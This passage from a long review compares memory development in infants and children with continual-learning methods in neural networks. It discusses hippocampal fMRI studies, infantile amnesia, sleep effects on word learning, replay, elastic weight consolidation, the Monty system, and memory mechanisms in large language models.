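| Fast learning of facts that fit | An ordinary new bird settles quickly, a penguin slowly. | Children who know many birds retain a new ordinary bird no better than those who know few. |
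| Replay of related items | Her knowledge of sparrows is at some risk, her knowledge of spoons is not. | Unrelated knowledge suffers just as much. |
| Selective transfer | She keeps "penguins swim". One penguin's limp stays in the hippocampus or fades. | Chance details transfer as fully as typical ones. |
| One network with spare capacity | She keeps the penguin and the general facts about birds in the same store. | Damage to one region destroys new memories and spares old ones. |
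| Categories in the hippocampus | After seeing several penguins that afternoon, she can recognise other kinds. | Hippocampal damage leaves such quick learning intact. |
| Inhibition on dendrites | Penguins and sparrows can share neurons if the context separates them. | Blocking the inhibition causes no extra interference. |

The existing experiments on children do not distinguish between these theories. Most three-year-olds who heard "koba" once had forgotten it within a month, which fits the original theory but would also fit any theory in which memories fade. Three-year-olds also remembered new words better when they had learned what the objects could do. This may be because the new facts fit what they already knew, or because they paid more attention.

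The benefit of the two-day delay in Darby and Sloutsky's study is more useful evidence, because a network of any size that learns only from new inputs cannot recover old answers while idle. Replay during the delay could explain the benefit, but so could easier retrieval. If replay is the explanation, we also need to know why Benear and colleagues found no such benefit after one night. The replay explanation also assumes that a four-year-old's hippocampus can already store overlapping events separately, which brain imaging can help test.

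## Brain measurements of memory in infants and children

Most of the evidence for two memory systems comes from adult patients and laboratory animals, which leaves open whether a baby's brain works the same way. Researchers study this with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. The other methods they use with awake infants do not reach structures as deep as the hippocampus, according to The Transmitter's *What infant fMRI is revealing about the developing mind*. But fMRI requires a still head, and babies can't be told to lie still. When Ellis, Skalaban and colleagues (2020) published *Re-imagining fMRI for awake behaving infants*, only a handful of the thousands of fMRI studies had tested awake infants.

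### Learning an order within minutes

In *Evidence of hippocampal learning in human infants*, Ellis, Skalaban and colleagues (2021) studied statistical learning, the process of picking up regularities in what one sees or hears. Seventeen infants between 3 and 24 months old watched colourful abstract images appear one per second. In some blocks, six images came in three fixed pairs, so image A was always followed by image B, but any of the pairs could come next. Nothing marked the pairs, so a baby could discover them only by tracking which images followed which. In the other blocks, six different images came in random order.

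In the first half of the experiment, the hippocampus responded about equally to both kinds of block. In the second half, it responded more strongly to the paired images, a difference that emerged after about two minutes of seeing them. Ellis and colleagues found no relation between this effect and age, although the hippocampus roughly doubled in volume over that age range. They concluded that the hippocampus can support this kind of learning from about three months.

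The claim about three-month-olds depends on that missing correlation with age. Only 24 of 79 scanning sessions gave enough usable data, because in the others the babies saw too few blocks, moved too much or looked away. With so few sessions, a true correlation of about 0.4 in either direction would be hard to rule out. The experiment also had no behavioural test, so it cannot show whether babies with stronger responses had learned the pairs better. The fMRI data also could not show whether the signal began in the hippocampus or reflected activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that showed the same pattern.

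### Remembering a picture seen once

Remembering a single event is a different task from learning a repeated sequence. In *Hippocampal encoding of memories in human infants*, Yates, Fel and colleagues (2025) showed 26 infants, aged 4 months to 2 years, photographs of unfamiliar faces, objects and scenes. About a minute after seeing each photograph, the infants saw it again beside a new one of the same kind. The researchers counted a photograph as remembered if the baby looked at it longer than at the new one. They then compared the baby's brain activity when first seeing the remembered photographs with the activity when first seeing the others.

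The hippocampus, especially its back part, was more active for photographs that the babies later remembered. The effect was reliable only in babies over a year old, and ScienceAlert's *Brain Scans Confirm Babies Form Memories, Challenging Long-Held Beliefs* reports that 11 of the 13 in that age group showed it. Tristan Yates argues in the International Congress of Infant Studies' *Episodic-like memory in infancy* that weak data cannot fully explain the younger babies' result, because the photographs activated visual areas equally at both ages. That shows that the younger babies' scans worked, but a memory response may still be much smaller than a visual one, and 13 babies are too few to detect a small effect.

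The measure is also open to question. In the cat-and-dog experiments, babies showed memory by looking longer at the new animal, but here the researchers took longer looking at the old photograph as the sign of memory. Nicholas Turk-Browne, the senior author, told Columbia News that babies who have seen something just once tend to look at it more when it returns. But *The ubiquity of episodic-like memory during infancy* (Behm, Turk-Browne and Kibbe, 2025) reviews experiments in which babies from six to nine months old preferred the new picture after only a brief look at the old one. The researchers would count a baby who remembered a photograph but looked longer at the new one as having forgotten it. The hippocampus may therefore store single events before the age of one.

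### Why early memories do not last

Most people's earliest memories of particular events date from the age of three or four. Freud called the lack of earlier memories infantile amnesia. One explanation was that a baby's hippocampus is too immature to store events, but Yates and colleagues' result is evidence against this for children over one. The brain could still lose these memories later, or keep them but become unable to retrieve them.

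Experiments on rodents support both possibilities. New neurons form rapidly in the young hippocampus and can disrupt memories stored there. But researchers have recovered infant memories in grown mice by using light to reactivate the neurons that stored them, and reminders have also brought back infant memories in rodents. These recoveries fit McClelland and colleagues' suggestion that an adult's cues no longer match what the baby stored.

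In people, the evidence covers much shorter periods. The babies in the scanner had to remember a photograph for about a minute, so the result is weak evidence about a memory loss that takes years. In the crib mobile experiments, babies remembered for up to two weeks, but Behm and colleagues report that the extra kicking disappeared if the experimenters changed the room or parts of the mobile. A baby's memory may therefore last for some time but return only in almost exactly the original setting, which an adult rarely encounters again.

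### How knowledge can grow when memory for events is weak

Children learn a great deal about the world during the years they later forget. In BOLD's *Solving a paradox of children’s memory*, memory researcher Attila Keresztes calls them "champion learners with a catastrophically bad memory". The original theory has trouble explaining this because it derives general knowledge from stored events.

People with developmental amnesia have a hippocampus that shrank after a shortage of oxygen or blood, typically in their first year. They remember events poorly, but doctors often diagnose them only in later childhood, when they start to complain about their memory. Their general knowledge is relatively normal, so such knowledge can accumulate without a healthy hippocampus, although the surviving tissue may contribute.

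Ellis and colleagues offer another explanation, based on the two routes through the hippocampus in the category-learning model described earlier. The direct route, which picks up what experiences have in common, matures before the longer one. A baby could therefore learn regularities within minutes even if it cannot yet store separate events. The scans support this idea only weakly. The direct route is more prominent at the front of the hippocampus, and the learning effect was clearer there than at the back, but the difference was not significant. Ellis and colleagues also accept that babies' memory for events may be better than researchers think, in which case statistical learning could depend on it.

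Keresztes and colleagues (2018), in *Hippocampal maturation drives memory from generalization to specificity*, extend the idea to later childhood. They propose that the parts of the hippocampus that support detailed memories mature more slowly than those that support generalisation, so children's memories shift from the general to the specific. *From the General to the Specific*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that the hippocampus keeps developing into adolescence, although researchers had assumed it was more or less mature by age six. Keresztes cautions that most of the evidence compares children of different ages instead of following the same children over time, so differences in schooling, for example, could look like development.

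### Generalising without remembering the details

Behavioural experiments have tested whether children need to remember particular events to generalise from them. In *Contingency of semantic generalization on episodic specificity varies across development*, Ngo, Benear and colleagues (2021) showed 70 children aged three to eight and 29 adults cartoon characters collecting their favourite things. One character might collect four musical instruments, each in a different place. Participants then chose which new object the character would like, and answered questions about which objects they had seen, what these looked like and where the character had found them. Each question had three possible answers.

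Adults were more likely to generalise correctly about a character if they remembered where it had found its objects. Children showed no such link, though both groups did better if they remembered which objects the character had collected. The adult result comes from only 20 people, because the researchers left out nine with perfect scores on one of the tests. Unlike the adults, the children had also seen examples of the questions beforehand.

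Three- to five-year-olds generalised less well than older children, but memory for places did not improve with age, so the results do not fit a simple shift from general to specific memory. Ngo and colleagues find the lack of improvement surprising, since earlier studies consistently found it, and suggest that their task had unusually many pairings to remember. By contrast, *The development of acquired equivalence from childhood to adulthood*, a study of 265 people, found that generalisation was already at adult level after age six, while the learning of pairs kept improving.

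A later experiment suggests that some kinds of generalisation are more closely linked to memory for specific examples than others. Karjack, Newcombe and Ngo (2025), in *The dependence of children's generalization on episodic memory varies with age*, showed 121 children aged three to eight animals moving into two towns. All the mammals went to one town and all the birds to the other. Within a town, all the horses, for example, lived by the castle, each in its own spot. Children who remembered the exact spots better were also better at placing a new horse, and this link grew stronger with age. Memory for the spots had no detectable link with placing a new species, such as a pig, in the right town. Younger children in particular could often place a new animal correctly without reliable memory of the ones they had seen.

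### What remains after two weeks

Schommartz, Lembcke and colleagues (2025), in *Neural correlates and reinstatement of recent and remote memory in children*, scanned 49 children aged five to seven as they recalled what they had learned, and compared them with 39 young adults. They chose children of this age partly because younger children rarely manage an active task in a scanner. The three- and four-year-olds in most of the word-learning and interference experiments therefore fall between the ages of the scanned babies and the scanned schoolchildren.

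Participants learned the exact position of an object in a scene, such as a fox in a pine forest, by making up a story about it. They practised two to four times, aiming for at least 83% correct. In the scanner, they saw the object, tried to picture its scene and then chose among three nearby positions. The researchers tested them about 30 minutes after learning, after one night and after two weeks, and counted only the positions they had initially learned correctly.

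Children remembered less than adults at every delay, by about 15 percentage points after 30 minutes, 11 after a night and 13 after two weeks. Schommartz and colleagues conclude that children consolidate memories less robustly. But the gap was already there after half an hour and did not grow, so most of the children's disadvantage seems to arise soon after learning. Munro and colleagues found a similar pattern when two-year-olds tried to say new words.

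In both children and adults, the hippocampus was about as active for memories formed two weeks earlier as for recent ones. Over the two weeks, activity in several other regions, including areas that process objects and scenes, increased more in adults than in children. This is consistent with the neocortex still maturing at age six.

The researchers also compared participants' brain activity patterns as they tried to picture different scenes of the same type, such as two forests. After two weeks, these patterns had become alike in two prefrontal regions in children but not in adults, as if the children were recalling "a forest" instead of the particular one. Children who showed more of this general pattern remembered fewer positions. The evidence for the age difference is fairly weak, because the change over time differed between children and adults in only one of the regions, and only at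 the edge of statistical significance. The test scored only exact positions, so it could not show whether a general memory of forests helped the children in any other way.

### Naps, nights and new words

Sleep could help explain why the preschoolers in Darby and Sloutsky's study did better after two days, if the hippocampus replays the day's events to the neocortex during sleep. Young children's naps consist largely of slow-wave sleep, the deep stage in which this replay is thought to occur. *Prior Exposure and Toddlers’ Sleep-Related Memory for Novel Words* (Axelsson, Swinton and colleagues, 2021) reviews three earlier experiments on naps and adds a fourth with 40 toddlers.

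| Age | How children learned the words | Children who napped | Children who stayed awake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months | Two words, each taught with an object | Improved over two hours | No change |
| 3 years | Words in storybooks | Remembered more, up to a week later | Remembered less |
| 2½ years | Four words, worked out by elimination | No loss by the next morning | Clear loss by the next morning |
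| 2½ years | The same, with the object then named directly | Kept the words | Kept the words about as well |

In the third experiment, the children who had stayed awake also slept that night, but they still did worse the next morning than those who had napped. This suggests that sleep soon after learning matters most for weak memories. In the fourth experiment, hearing the object named directly made the words easier to remember, and the nap made no reliable difference.

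That negative result is not strong evidence against an effect. Axelsson and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a very large nap effect of 0.95 standard deviations. With 20 children in each group, the study would miss an effect of 0.5 standard deviations about two times in three. Each child also learned only four words, so the scores were coarse.

Axelsson and colleagues suggest that naps help when a memory is weak and add little when it is already strong. They also discuss a theory that sleep most helps memories of intermediate strength. Studies of adults have produced results in both directions, and the second theory can explain almost any result unless researchers measure the strength of the memories beforehand. The evidence on night sleep is also mixed. Schommartz and colleagues note that earlier studies found overnight benefits in children aged 7 to 12 with arbitrary material,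 but the younger children in their own study showed no such benefit with well-practised scenes. Their experiment had no group that stayed awake, so it could not isolate the effect of sleep.

### Which arrangement the scans support

Studies with small samples of infants can show that a brain region responds to something, but they are much less able to show when that response begins or that a younger group lacks it.

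Even so, the findings better fit an early memory system that is arranged differently from the adult one than a smaller copy of it. The hippocampal response to regularities appears at a younger age than the response to single events, and children can generalise without the detailed memories that adults seem to use. Engineers who give a network an exact store of past events to train a slower learner are copying abilities that take years to mature in people. The early system may be a better guide to how children form categories quickly, but it is a poorer guide to retention, since the five- to seven-year-olds forgot more than the adults even when both had learned the material well.

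## Tests of networks with memory parts modelled on the brain

*Episodic looking* (2026) notes that most networks modelled on complementary learning systems concentrate on storing and replaying events. Other networks copy the way connections between neurons resist change, or the way a small patch of cortex may build a model of an object. Each of these approaches has reduced forgetting in some test. Fewer tests include a plain method with the same storage and computing time, a comparison needed to show that the resemblance to the brain is what helps.

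### Replaying stored examples

Experience replay is the simplest of these methods. The program keeps some old examples in a store, called a buffer, and adds a few of them to every training step. In the analogy with the brain, the buffer stands for the hippocampus and the network for the neocortex.

The buffer is small, so the program has to choose what to keep. A common rule, reservoir sampling, gives every example seen so far an equal chance of being in the buffer. When the 10,000th picture arrives and the buffer holds 500, the new picture has a 5% chance of being kept, in which case it replaces a random old one.

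Prabhu, Torr and Dokania compared many such methods in *GDumb* (2020). In one test, a network learned CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, two categories at a time. It could train on each picture only once unless the picture was in its buffer, and at the end it had to choose among all ten categories.

| Method | Extra storage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on each pair in turn | None | 15% |
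| Replay of generated pictures | 34.5 MB | 15% |
| Replay of 1,000 stored pictures | 3.1 MB | 41% |
| Replay of the stored pictures most at risk from the new training | 3.1 MB | 48% |
| GDumb, with 1,000 stored pictures | 3.1 MB | 61% |

GDumb is a control with no special way of learning continually. It stores pictures in a buffer as they arrive and keeps the categories balanced by discarding pictures from the largest one. When a user needs an answer, it trains a new network from scratch on the buffer alone. It learns nothing from discarded pictures, so a method that does worse with the same buffer has gained nothing overall from the rest of the data. GDumb had an advantage in this test because it could go through its buffer many times, while the other methods had a single pass through the new pictures.

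The result reversed in a test that allowed many passes. Networks learned 100 categories of photograph in 20 steps, with 2,000 stored pictures. GDumb ended at 24%, while two replay methods designed for this kind of test reached 43% and 47%. The replay methods had evidently learned something useful from pictures they did not keep. GDumb is a poor model of a brain, since people don't relearn everything before answering a question, but its score is a minimum that a memory part should beat.

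*Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (2024) describes a similar control, in which a fixed random transformation of the pixels replaces the network's learned inner layers. The transformation cannot forget because it is never trained. It did better than the representations that networks learned from a stream of pictures. A network can therefore appear to remember well without having learned anything useful about how pictures are structured.

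Replay has improved since then. The method in *Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) stores a reference copy of the network's representation along with each old picture, so that training can keep the representation from drifting. It reduced forgetting by 6 to 9 percentage points compared with ordinary replay on four standard picture collections. It needs little extra computing but more storage for each example.

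Replay can also make training much slower. In *Forget Forgetting* (2025), a language model learned eight tasks in a row. Training with replay took 2.3 to 3.3 times as long as ordinary training, depending on buffer size. The average score was between 0.33 and 0.40 with replay, compared with 0.35 for ordinary training.

### Replaying generated examples

Privacy rules may forbid a developer to keep old data, and it is doubtful that a brain could store every pixel of what it has seen. Van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias (2020), in *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks*, therefore worked on generative replay, in which a second network produces imitations of the old examples. It has three steps:

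1. On the first task, the program trains a classifier and a generator. The generator compresses pictures into a few numbers and learns to turn such numbers back into pictures.
2. Before the next task, the generator turns random numbers into pictures like those of the old task, and the old classifier labels them.
3. Both networks then train on the new pictures mixed with the generated ones, and the program repeats the last two steps for every further task.

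The researchers tested generative replay on handwritten digits, learned two at a time. It was the only method tested that learned to tell all ten digits apart without being told which pair a digit came from. Even one generated digit for every 128 new ones was enough to beat every method without replay. A generator with only ten units in each inner layer produced poor digits, but accuracy fell only moderately.

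A control experiment suggests that a few poor examples were enough because the classifier only had to keep its knowledge of the old digits, which takes far less data than acquiring it. When the researchers reset the classifier to random weights before each task, so that it had to relearn the old digits from the replay, a few such examples were no longer enough. This result makes it more plausible that a few imperfect replays during sleep could protect what a child already knows.

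Ordinary generative replay performed poorly on harder tests. In one, a network learned 100 tasks, each with the pixels of the digits scrambled differently, and accuracy declined rapidly after about 15 tasks. On photographs in 100 categories, the method did worse than no protection against forgetting, because the generated photographs were of poor quality. Van de Ven and colleagues then made four changes to the method based on the brain, and removed them one at a time to see what each contributed.

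| Change | Feature of the brain it imitates | What happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| The generator becomes part of the classifier, as backward connections | The hippocampus sits at the top of the cortex's processing hierarchy | Little change in accuracy, but the system needed a separate generator |
| The generator can produce a chosen category | People can control what they recall | Accuracy fell |
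| A different set of units switches off for each category the generator produces | The brain processes things differently in different contexts | Accuracy fell |
| The network replays inner representations instead of pixels | Mental images do not travel back to the retina | Accuracy fell most |

The improved system outperformed the best existing method on the 100 scrambled tasks. When combined with a method for protecting weights, it classified 34% of the photographs correctly. Guessing would give 1%, and a network that could recognise only the last group of ten categories would score at most 10%. A network trained on all the data together still did far better.

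Removing the parts one by one can show which of them help, but not whether they help because they resemble a brain. The change with the clearest basis in anatomy, merging the two networks, made the system smaller and barely affected its accuracy. The system also needed a fifth change, taken from engineering, which labels each generated picture with a probability for every category instead of a single answer. The most useful change, replaying inner representations, used early layers that the researchers had pretrained on similar photographs and then frozen. They intended this to imitate development, in which the early visual areas settle first, but it also means that the gain depended partly on earlier experience.

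### Protecting important weights

In the brain, some connections change more easily than others, depending partly on their history. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, gives a network something similar. It estimates how important each weight is to the old task and resists changes to the important ones. During training on a new task, it minimises

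$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights together, and $L_{\text{new}}$ is the error on the new task. $\theta_i$ is the current value of weight $i$, and $\theta_i^*$ is its value at the end of the old task. $F_i$, the weight's Fisher information, measures its importance by how sharply the network's answer probabilities on the old task change when the weight changes. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back towards its old value, harder the further the weight moves, and the spring is stiffer for important weights.

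The two-weight unit that learned horses and then zebras shows both the benefit and a limitation. Its weights are (0.5, 0.5) after it trains on the horse. Both weights have an importance of 1 because the horse has both features. The table shows the final weights after further training on the zebra alone.

| $\lambda$ | Final weights | Horse's score (should be 1) | Zebra's score (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
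| 0 (no protection) | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 9 | (0.45, 0.5) | 0.95 | 0.45 |

Stronger protection of the old weights helps the network remember the horse but makes it worse at learning the zebra. EWC never reaches the weights (0, 1), which would work for both animals, because it penalises the fall in one weight and the rise in the other separately.

EWC's more serious failure is on class-incremental tests. Prabhu and colleagues collected results for handwritten digits in which EWC scored 98.6% when the network was told which pair a digit belonged to, but 19.8% when it was not. The lower score is about what a network would get if it knew only the last pair. GDumb, with 4,400 stored digits, scored 97.8% on the same test. EWC's penalty contains no information about how digits from different pairs differ. Van de Ven and colleagues suggest that replay does better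 because it preserves the right answers to old inputs, whereas EWC preserves only the weights.

EWC can still be the better choice for some networks. *Layers Matter* (2026) compares it with replay on a sequence of photograph tasks, using replay buffers of 500, 2,000 and 6,200 pictures. Replay did better at every buffer size on ResNets, a deep kind of network, but EWC did better at every size on a small network trained from scratch. The largest buffer took up about as much storage as the extra numbers EWC needs for the small network.

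*Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks* (2025) presents a newer method, MESU, that aims to ease the stability–plasticity dilemma. MESU stores an uncertainty estimate for each weight. The more uncertain a weight is, the more it changes during learning, and old certainty gradually fades. The method works without information about when one task ends and another begins. On 200 scrambled-digit tasks in a row, MESU was more accurate than established methods and better at learning further tasks.

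This is one of the stronger recent results for weight protection, but the scrambled-digit tasks use the same ten answers throughout, so they do not pose the problem on which EWC fails. *Apprentissage continu des IA* (2026) also reports less forgetting in a test in which the network learned objects in stages. The idea has some support in neuroscience, since the article says recent work suggests that real synapses also weigh new evidence by how uncertain they are.

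### Networks with fast and slow learners

A third group of designs copies the division between a fast learner and a slow one. In *DualNet*, Pham, Liu and Hoi (2021) trained a fast network on labelled examples of the current task, while a slow one learned general features of the pictures without labels. They reported large gains over earlier methods on two collections of pictures.

Arani, Sarfraz and Zonooz (2022), in *Learning Fast, Learning Slow*, combined replay with two slower copies of the network, in a method called CLS-ER. The working network trains on new pictures and on pictures from a buffer. One copy follows its weights closely and serves as a short-term memory, and the other follows them slowly and serves as a long-term one. An extra term in the error keeps the working network's answers close to those of the copies. *SuRe* (2025), which uses a similar pair of learners in a language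 model, gives the usual rule for the slow one:

$$\theta^{\text{slow}}_{\text{new}} = \beta\,\theta^{\text{slow}} + (1-\beta)\,\theta^{\text{fast}}$$

If $\beta$ is 0.99, each step moves the slow weight 1% of the way towards the fast one. If a fast weight jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the slow weight reaches about 0.10 after 10 steps, 0.63 after 100 and 0.99 after 500. A brief disturbance therefore hardly affects the slow weight, but a long block of zebras would change it almost as much as the fast one. Because averaging protects old knowledge only against changes that soon reverse, CLS-ER needs its buffer to protect against longer-lasting ones.

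GDumb provides a rough check on whether these memory parts help. Arani, Sarfraz and Zonooz report in *CLS ER*, the page for its code, that CLS-ER scored 92.1% on handwritten digits with 500 stored examples and no information about the task. GDumb scored 91.9%. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, with the same number of stored examples, CLS-ER scored 75% and GDumb 46%. CLS-ER therefore had almost no advantage on the easy material, but on the harder material it clearly learned from pictures it had seen but not stored. The two sets of experiments differed in other details, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

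That comparison matches the number of stored pictures but not the total storage. In Prabhu and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, 1,000 pictures took up 3.07 MB and a spare copy of the network 4.38 MB. CLS-ER keeps two spare copies, which at that size would need as much storage as about 2,850 pictures. GDumb gained 26 percentage points when its buffer grew from 200 pictures to 1,000, so the extra storage could matter a great deal. *LibContinual* (2025) argues that comparisons of published accuracies are often misleading for this reason, and proposes a single budget that covers both the network and everything a method stores.

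Even if a network with memory parts modelled on the brain outperformed another network with equal storage, that would not show that the brain's arrangement explains the gain. Engineers often average a network's weights to make training steadier, even when the data never change, and such averages have little in common with a hippocampus that stores separate events.

*A Neural Network Model of Complementary Learning Systems* (2025) describes a design closer to the theory. One network stores distinct patterns, as the hippocampus might, and a generator builds general knowledge from replays of them. However, the design assigns the completion of partial memories to the neocortex, whereas McClelland and colleagues assigned it to the hippocampus.

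### A separate model for each object

*Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of Monty, a system that does not use a conventional neural network. Monty follows a theory by Jeff Hawkins and others about cortical columns, small units that repeat across the neocortex. According to the theory, each column learns models of whole objects by combining what it senses with how the eye or finger moves.

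Monty observes an object through a narrow window, one small patch at a time. As the window moves, Monty calculates the window's new position on the object and stores the direction the surface faces there, along with its curvature and colour. A model of a mug is a list of such points in the mug's own coordinates. Monty learns by adding points to the list, so it needs to observe each point only once.

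To recognise an object, Monty starts with many guesses about what it is, how it is turned and which part is in view. Each movement adds to or subtracts from the evidence for each guess. If a guess is "mug, near the rim" and the next patch is flat, the guess loses support. A mismatch in surface direction can count against a guess, but a mismatch in colour cannot. Leadholm and colleagues built in this shape bias to imitate people.

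The tests used 77 simulated household objects, such as cups, cutlery and boxes, which Monty usually studied from 14 angles each.

| Test | Objects named correctly |
|---|---|
| Angles seen during learning | 98.6% |
| New angles | 93.0% |
| New angles and noisy measurements | 88.1% |
| The same, with every object coloured blue | 73.1% |

In a separate experiment with fewer views, Monty named about 50% of the objects correctly after one view of each and 88% after eight. Guessing would give 1.3%. Leadholm and colleagues gave the same views to a vision transformer, a widely used kind of image network. Trained from scratch, it named about 30% correctly after one view. A version pretrained on 14 million photographs named objects about as well as Monty but was much worse at judging their orientation.

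In the continual learning test, Monty learned the 77 objects one at a time, without further training on earlier ones. After each new object, it was tested on all those learned so far. Its accuracy declined only slightly, mainly because it confused similar objects more often as their number grew. The pretrained transformer forgot earlier objects severely, even though the researchers stopped its training on each object early to limit this.

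This is one of the clearest recent demonstrations of a single learner that needs few examples and keeps what it learned. The design makes forgetting unlikely because each new object gets its own model, so points in the spoon's model can't overwrite those in the mug's. Using a separate network for every task would have a similar effect.

The comparison also left out the strongest conventional alternatives to Monty. The transformer had no replay and was trained in the ordinary way on one object at a time, which is close to the worst case for such a network. A fairer control would freeze the pretrained transformer and store one prototype per object, as in the zebra and horse example. Like Monty, that system could not forget. These tests don't show whether Monty would beat it, although Monty would probably keep its advantage in judging angles.

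Leadholm and colleagues discuss the objection that Monty grows with every object it learns. They reply that after learning all 77 objects, it stored about 4 million numbers, against 86 million in the transformer, and that earlier work found little forgetting in a similar model of fixed size. But at that rate, about 52,000 numbers per object, Monty would match the transformer's size after some 1,650 objects. Recognition also slows in proportion to the number of objects Monty knows. They expect later versions to merge models that have parts in common, which would bring back some of the sharing that causes interference in ordinary networks.

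Training the pretrained transformer took about 528 million times as much computing as training Monty. Most of that difference comes from pretraining, which a developer does once and can use for many other tasks. The tests were also simpler than a child's surroundings. Each object appeared alone and didn't move, and during learning Monty was given its name and exact orientation. Leadholm and colleagues designed Monty to learn eventually without this information, but did not test that in this study.

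### A proposal with three systems

In all these designs, engineers make most of the important decisions about learning, such as what to store, when to replay it and what to practise next. In March 2026, Dupoux and colleagues proposed that a machine make these decisions itself, using young children as their example. A toddler with a new toy may try things at random, watch another child, follow an adult's instructions or pause to imagine what the toy could do, and she switches between these without a teacher arranging it.

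The proposed machine has three systems and a memory for events:

- **System A** learns from observation. It predicts what it will see or hear next, and in doing so builds up representations and a model of the world.
- **System B** learns from action, by trying things and keeping what works, as a child does when she learns to walk.
- **System M** controls the other two. It does not process sights or movements itself. It monitors signals such as surprise, uncertainty and tiredness, and opens or closes the connections between A, B and the memory.

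A's model of the world would reduce the number of actions that B has to try, and B's movements would give A more informative things to see. Replay would be one of several modes that M can switch on. In a sleep-like state, M would cut off the senses and muscles and send stored events to A and B for further learning.

System M itself would not learn during the machine's life. Dupoux and colleagues suggest that evolution fixed its counterpart in animals, and they propose to find System M by a similar search. Each simulated machine would live and learn in a simulated world, and the search would score its whole life and adjust the starting design of the next machine. They acknowledge that this would take a great deal of computation, because each life provides just one result for the search, and they expect it to need millions of lives, each with millions of examples.

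Nobody has built or tested the complete system. Dupoux and colleagues call their proposal a tentative blueprint and think that fully autonomous learners with a broad range are probably decades away, though they give no calculation for that estimate. Parts of the system already exist separately, such as programs that replay their most surprising experiences more often, and EWC, which the researchers compare to the critical periods in which young animals learn certain things most easily.

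They also suggest how to judge a finished system. One test would count the attempts that people and machines need to learn an unfamiliar video game. Another would count the hours of speech a machine needs to reach a child's level in a language. Both would measure how quickly a learner picks something up, so to cover continual learning as well, the researchers would have to retest the learner months later, after it had moved on to other games or a second language.

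## Memory in large language models

Large language models can learn many new tasks from a few examples in their input, which narrows the gap between neural networks and children. A wide gap remains in retention, because by default nothing the models learn this way carries over to the next conversation. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), a model with 7 billion weights had to turn requests into software commands. It got 42% right by itself and 100% right when each request came with a worked answer. Without the worked answers, the score returns to 42%, because in-context learning does not change the weights.

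Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, call it a memory failure when a model does well with the information in front of it but badly without it. In a capability failure, the model does badly even with the information. Children can have memory failures too. Horst and Samuelson's two-year-olds chose the right object but could not find it by name five minutes later.

### In-context learning and weight change

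Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, compare the two ways a language model can learn with two that psychologists distinguish in people. A chess beginner learns in minutes how the knight moves, but needs years to develop a feeling for complicated positions. Russin and colleagues liken in-context learning to the first kind of learning and weight change to the second.

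Learning from the input also interferes with learning in the weights. A training step changes the weights more when the error is larger. A network that can already get the answer from its input makes few errors, so its weights hardly change. This could explain why people learn some things better when examples are grouped in blocks and others better when they are mixed, as in the gardening game.

Russin and colleagues trained neural networks to sort lines that varied in length and angle into two categories. In one version of the task, a single feature decided the category, so that short lines were A and long lines were B. In the other, both features mattered and no short rule worked. Some networks could learn only by changing their weights. Others had first practised on 12,000 similar tasks, so they could also learn in context.

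| What decides the category | People | Weight change only | Both kinds of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | Better in blocks | Better mixed | Better in blocks |
| Both features together | Better mixed | Better mixed | Better mixed |

When in-context learning worked, the network made few errors, so training changed its weights little and overwrote little. When it failed, the weights changed a lot, and training on category B in a block erased what the network had learned about category A.

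In a second task, people learned where coloured animals belonged on a grid, with colour setting one coordinate and the kind of animal setting the other. They studied 9 of the 25 combinations and had to infer the rest. After blocked practice 47 of 58 people succeeded, compared with 36 of 60 after mixed practice. Two older language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, also did well with just the nine examples in their input, and they too did better when the examples were blocked.

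The small networks had practised only on blocked tasks with simple rules, and Russin and colleagues confirmed that this practice determines whether an advantage for blocks appears, so they had partly built in the match with human learning. The language models are better evidence because nobody trained them for the task, but the researchers did not test what happens when the models' weights change.

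This competition also reduces how much a network retains. When Russin and colleagues randomly blocked a network's access to the examples in its input, it learned more slowly and made more errors. Its weights therefore changed more, and it did better on a later test without the examples. People who learn while holding more in mind also learn more slowly but retain more, as did the two-year-olds whose word lessons had gaps between examples. The comparison with children is only suggestive, because Russin and colleagues did not test any.

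There is some evidence that children struggle with rule-based categories but match adults on categories based on overall resemblance. A learner that starts with gradual change and acquires rapid inference through experience would show this pattern.

### Notes and retrieval

The simplest way to carry learning forward is to save text and put it into a later input, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. Companies have put this method into their products more clearly than any other. According to *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, most chat platforms now keep some written memory of their users. The coding agents Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, also automatically condense their long conversations so that they can continue.

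*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much such systems improve with experience. In one of its six tasks, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic column names. It scores higher if it needs fewer trial queries, so learning the names early helps. Halfway through, the researchers rename the tables, which makes some of what the system has learned wrong.

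They ran each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting fresh on every question. The gain is the share of the possible improvement that experience delivered:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score with experience} - \text{score without}}{\text{maximum score} - \text{score without}}$$

A system that scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, has a gain of 25%.

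| How the system keeps its experience | Model | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything stays in the input | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30 |
| Claude Code, one long conversation | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $39 |
| Notes that the model keeps updating | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $32 |
| Everything stays in the input | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18 |
| Mem0, which retrieves the ten most relevant memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18 |
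| ACE, a "playbook" updated after each question | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $63 |
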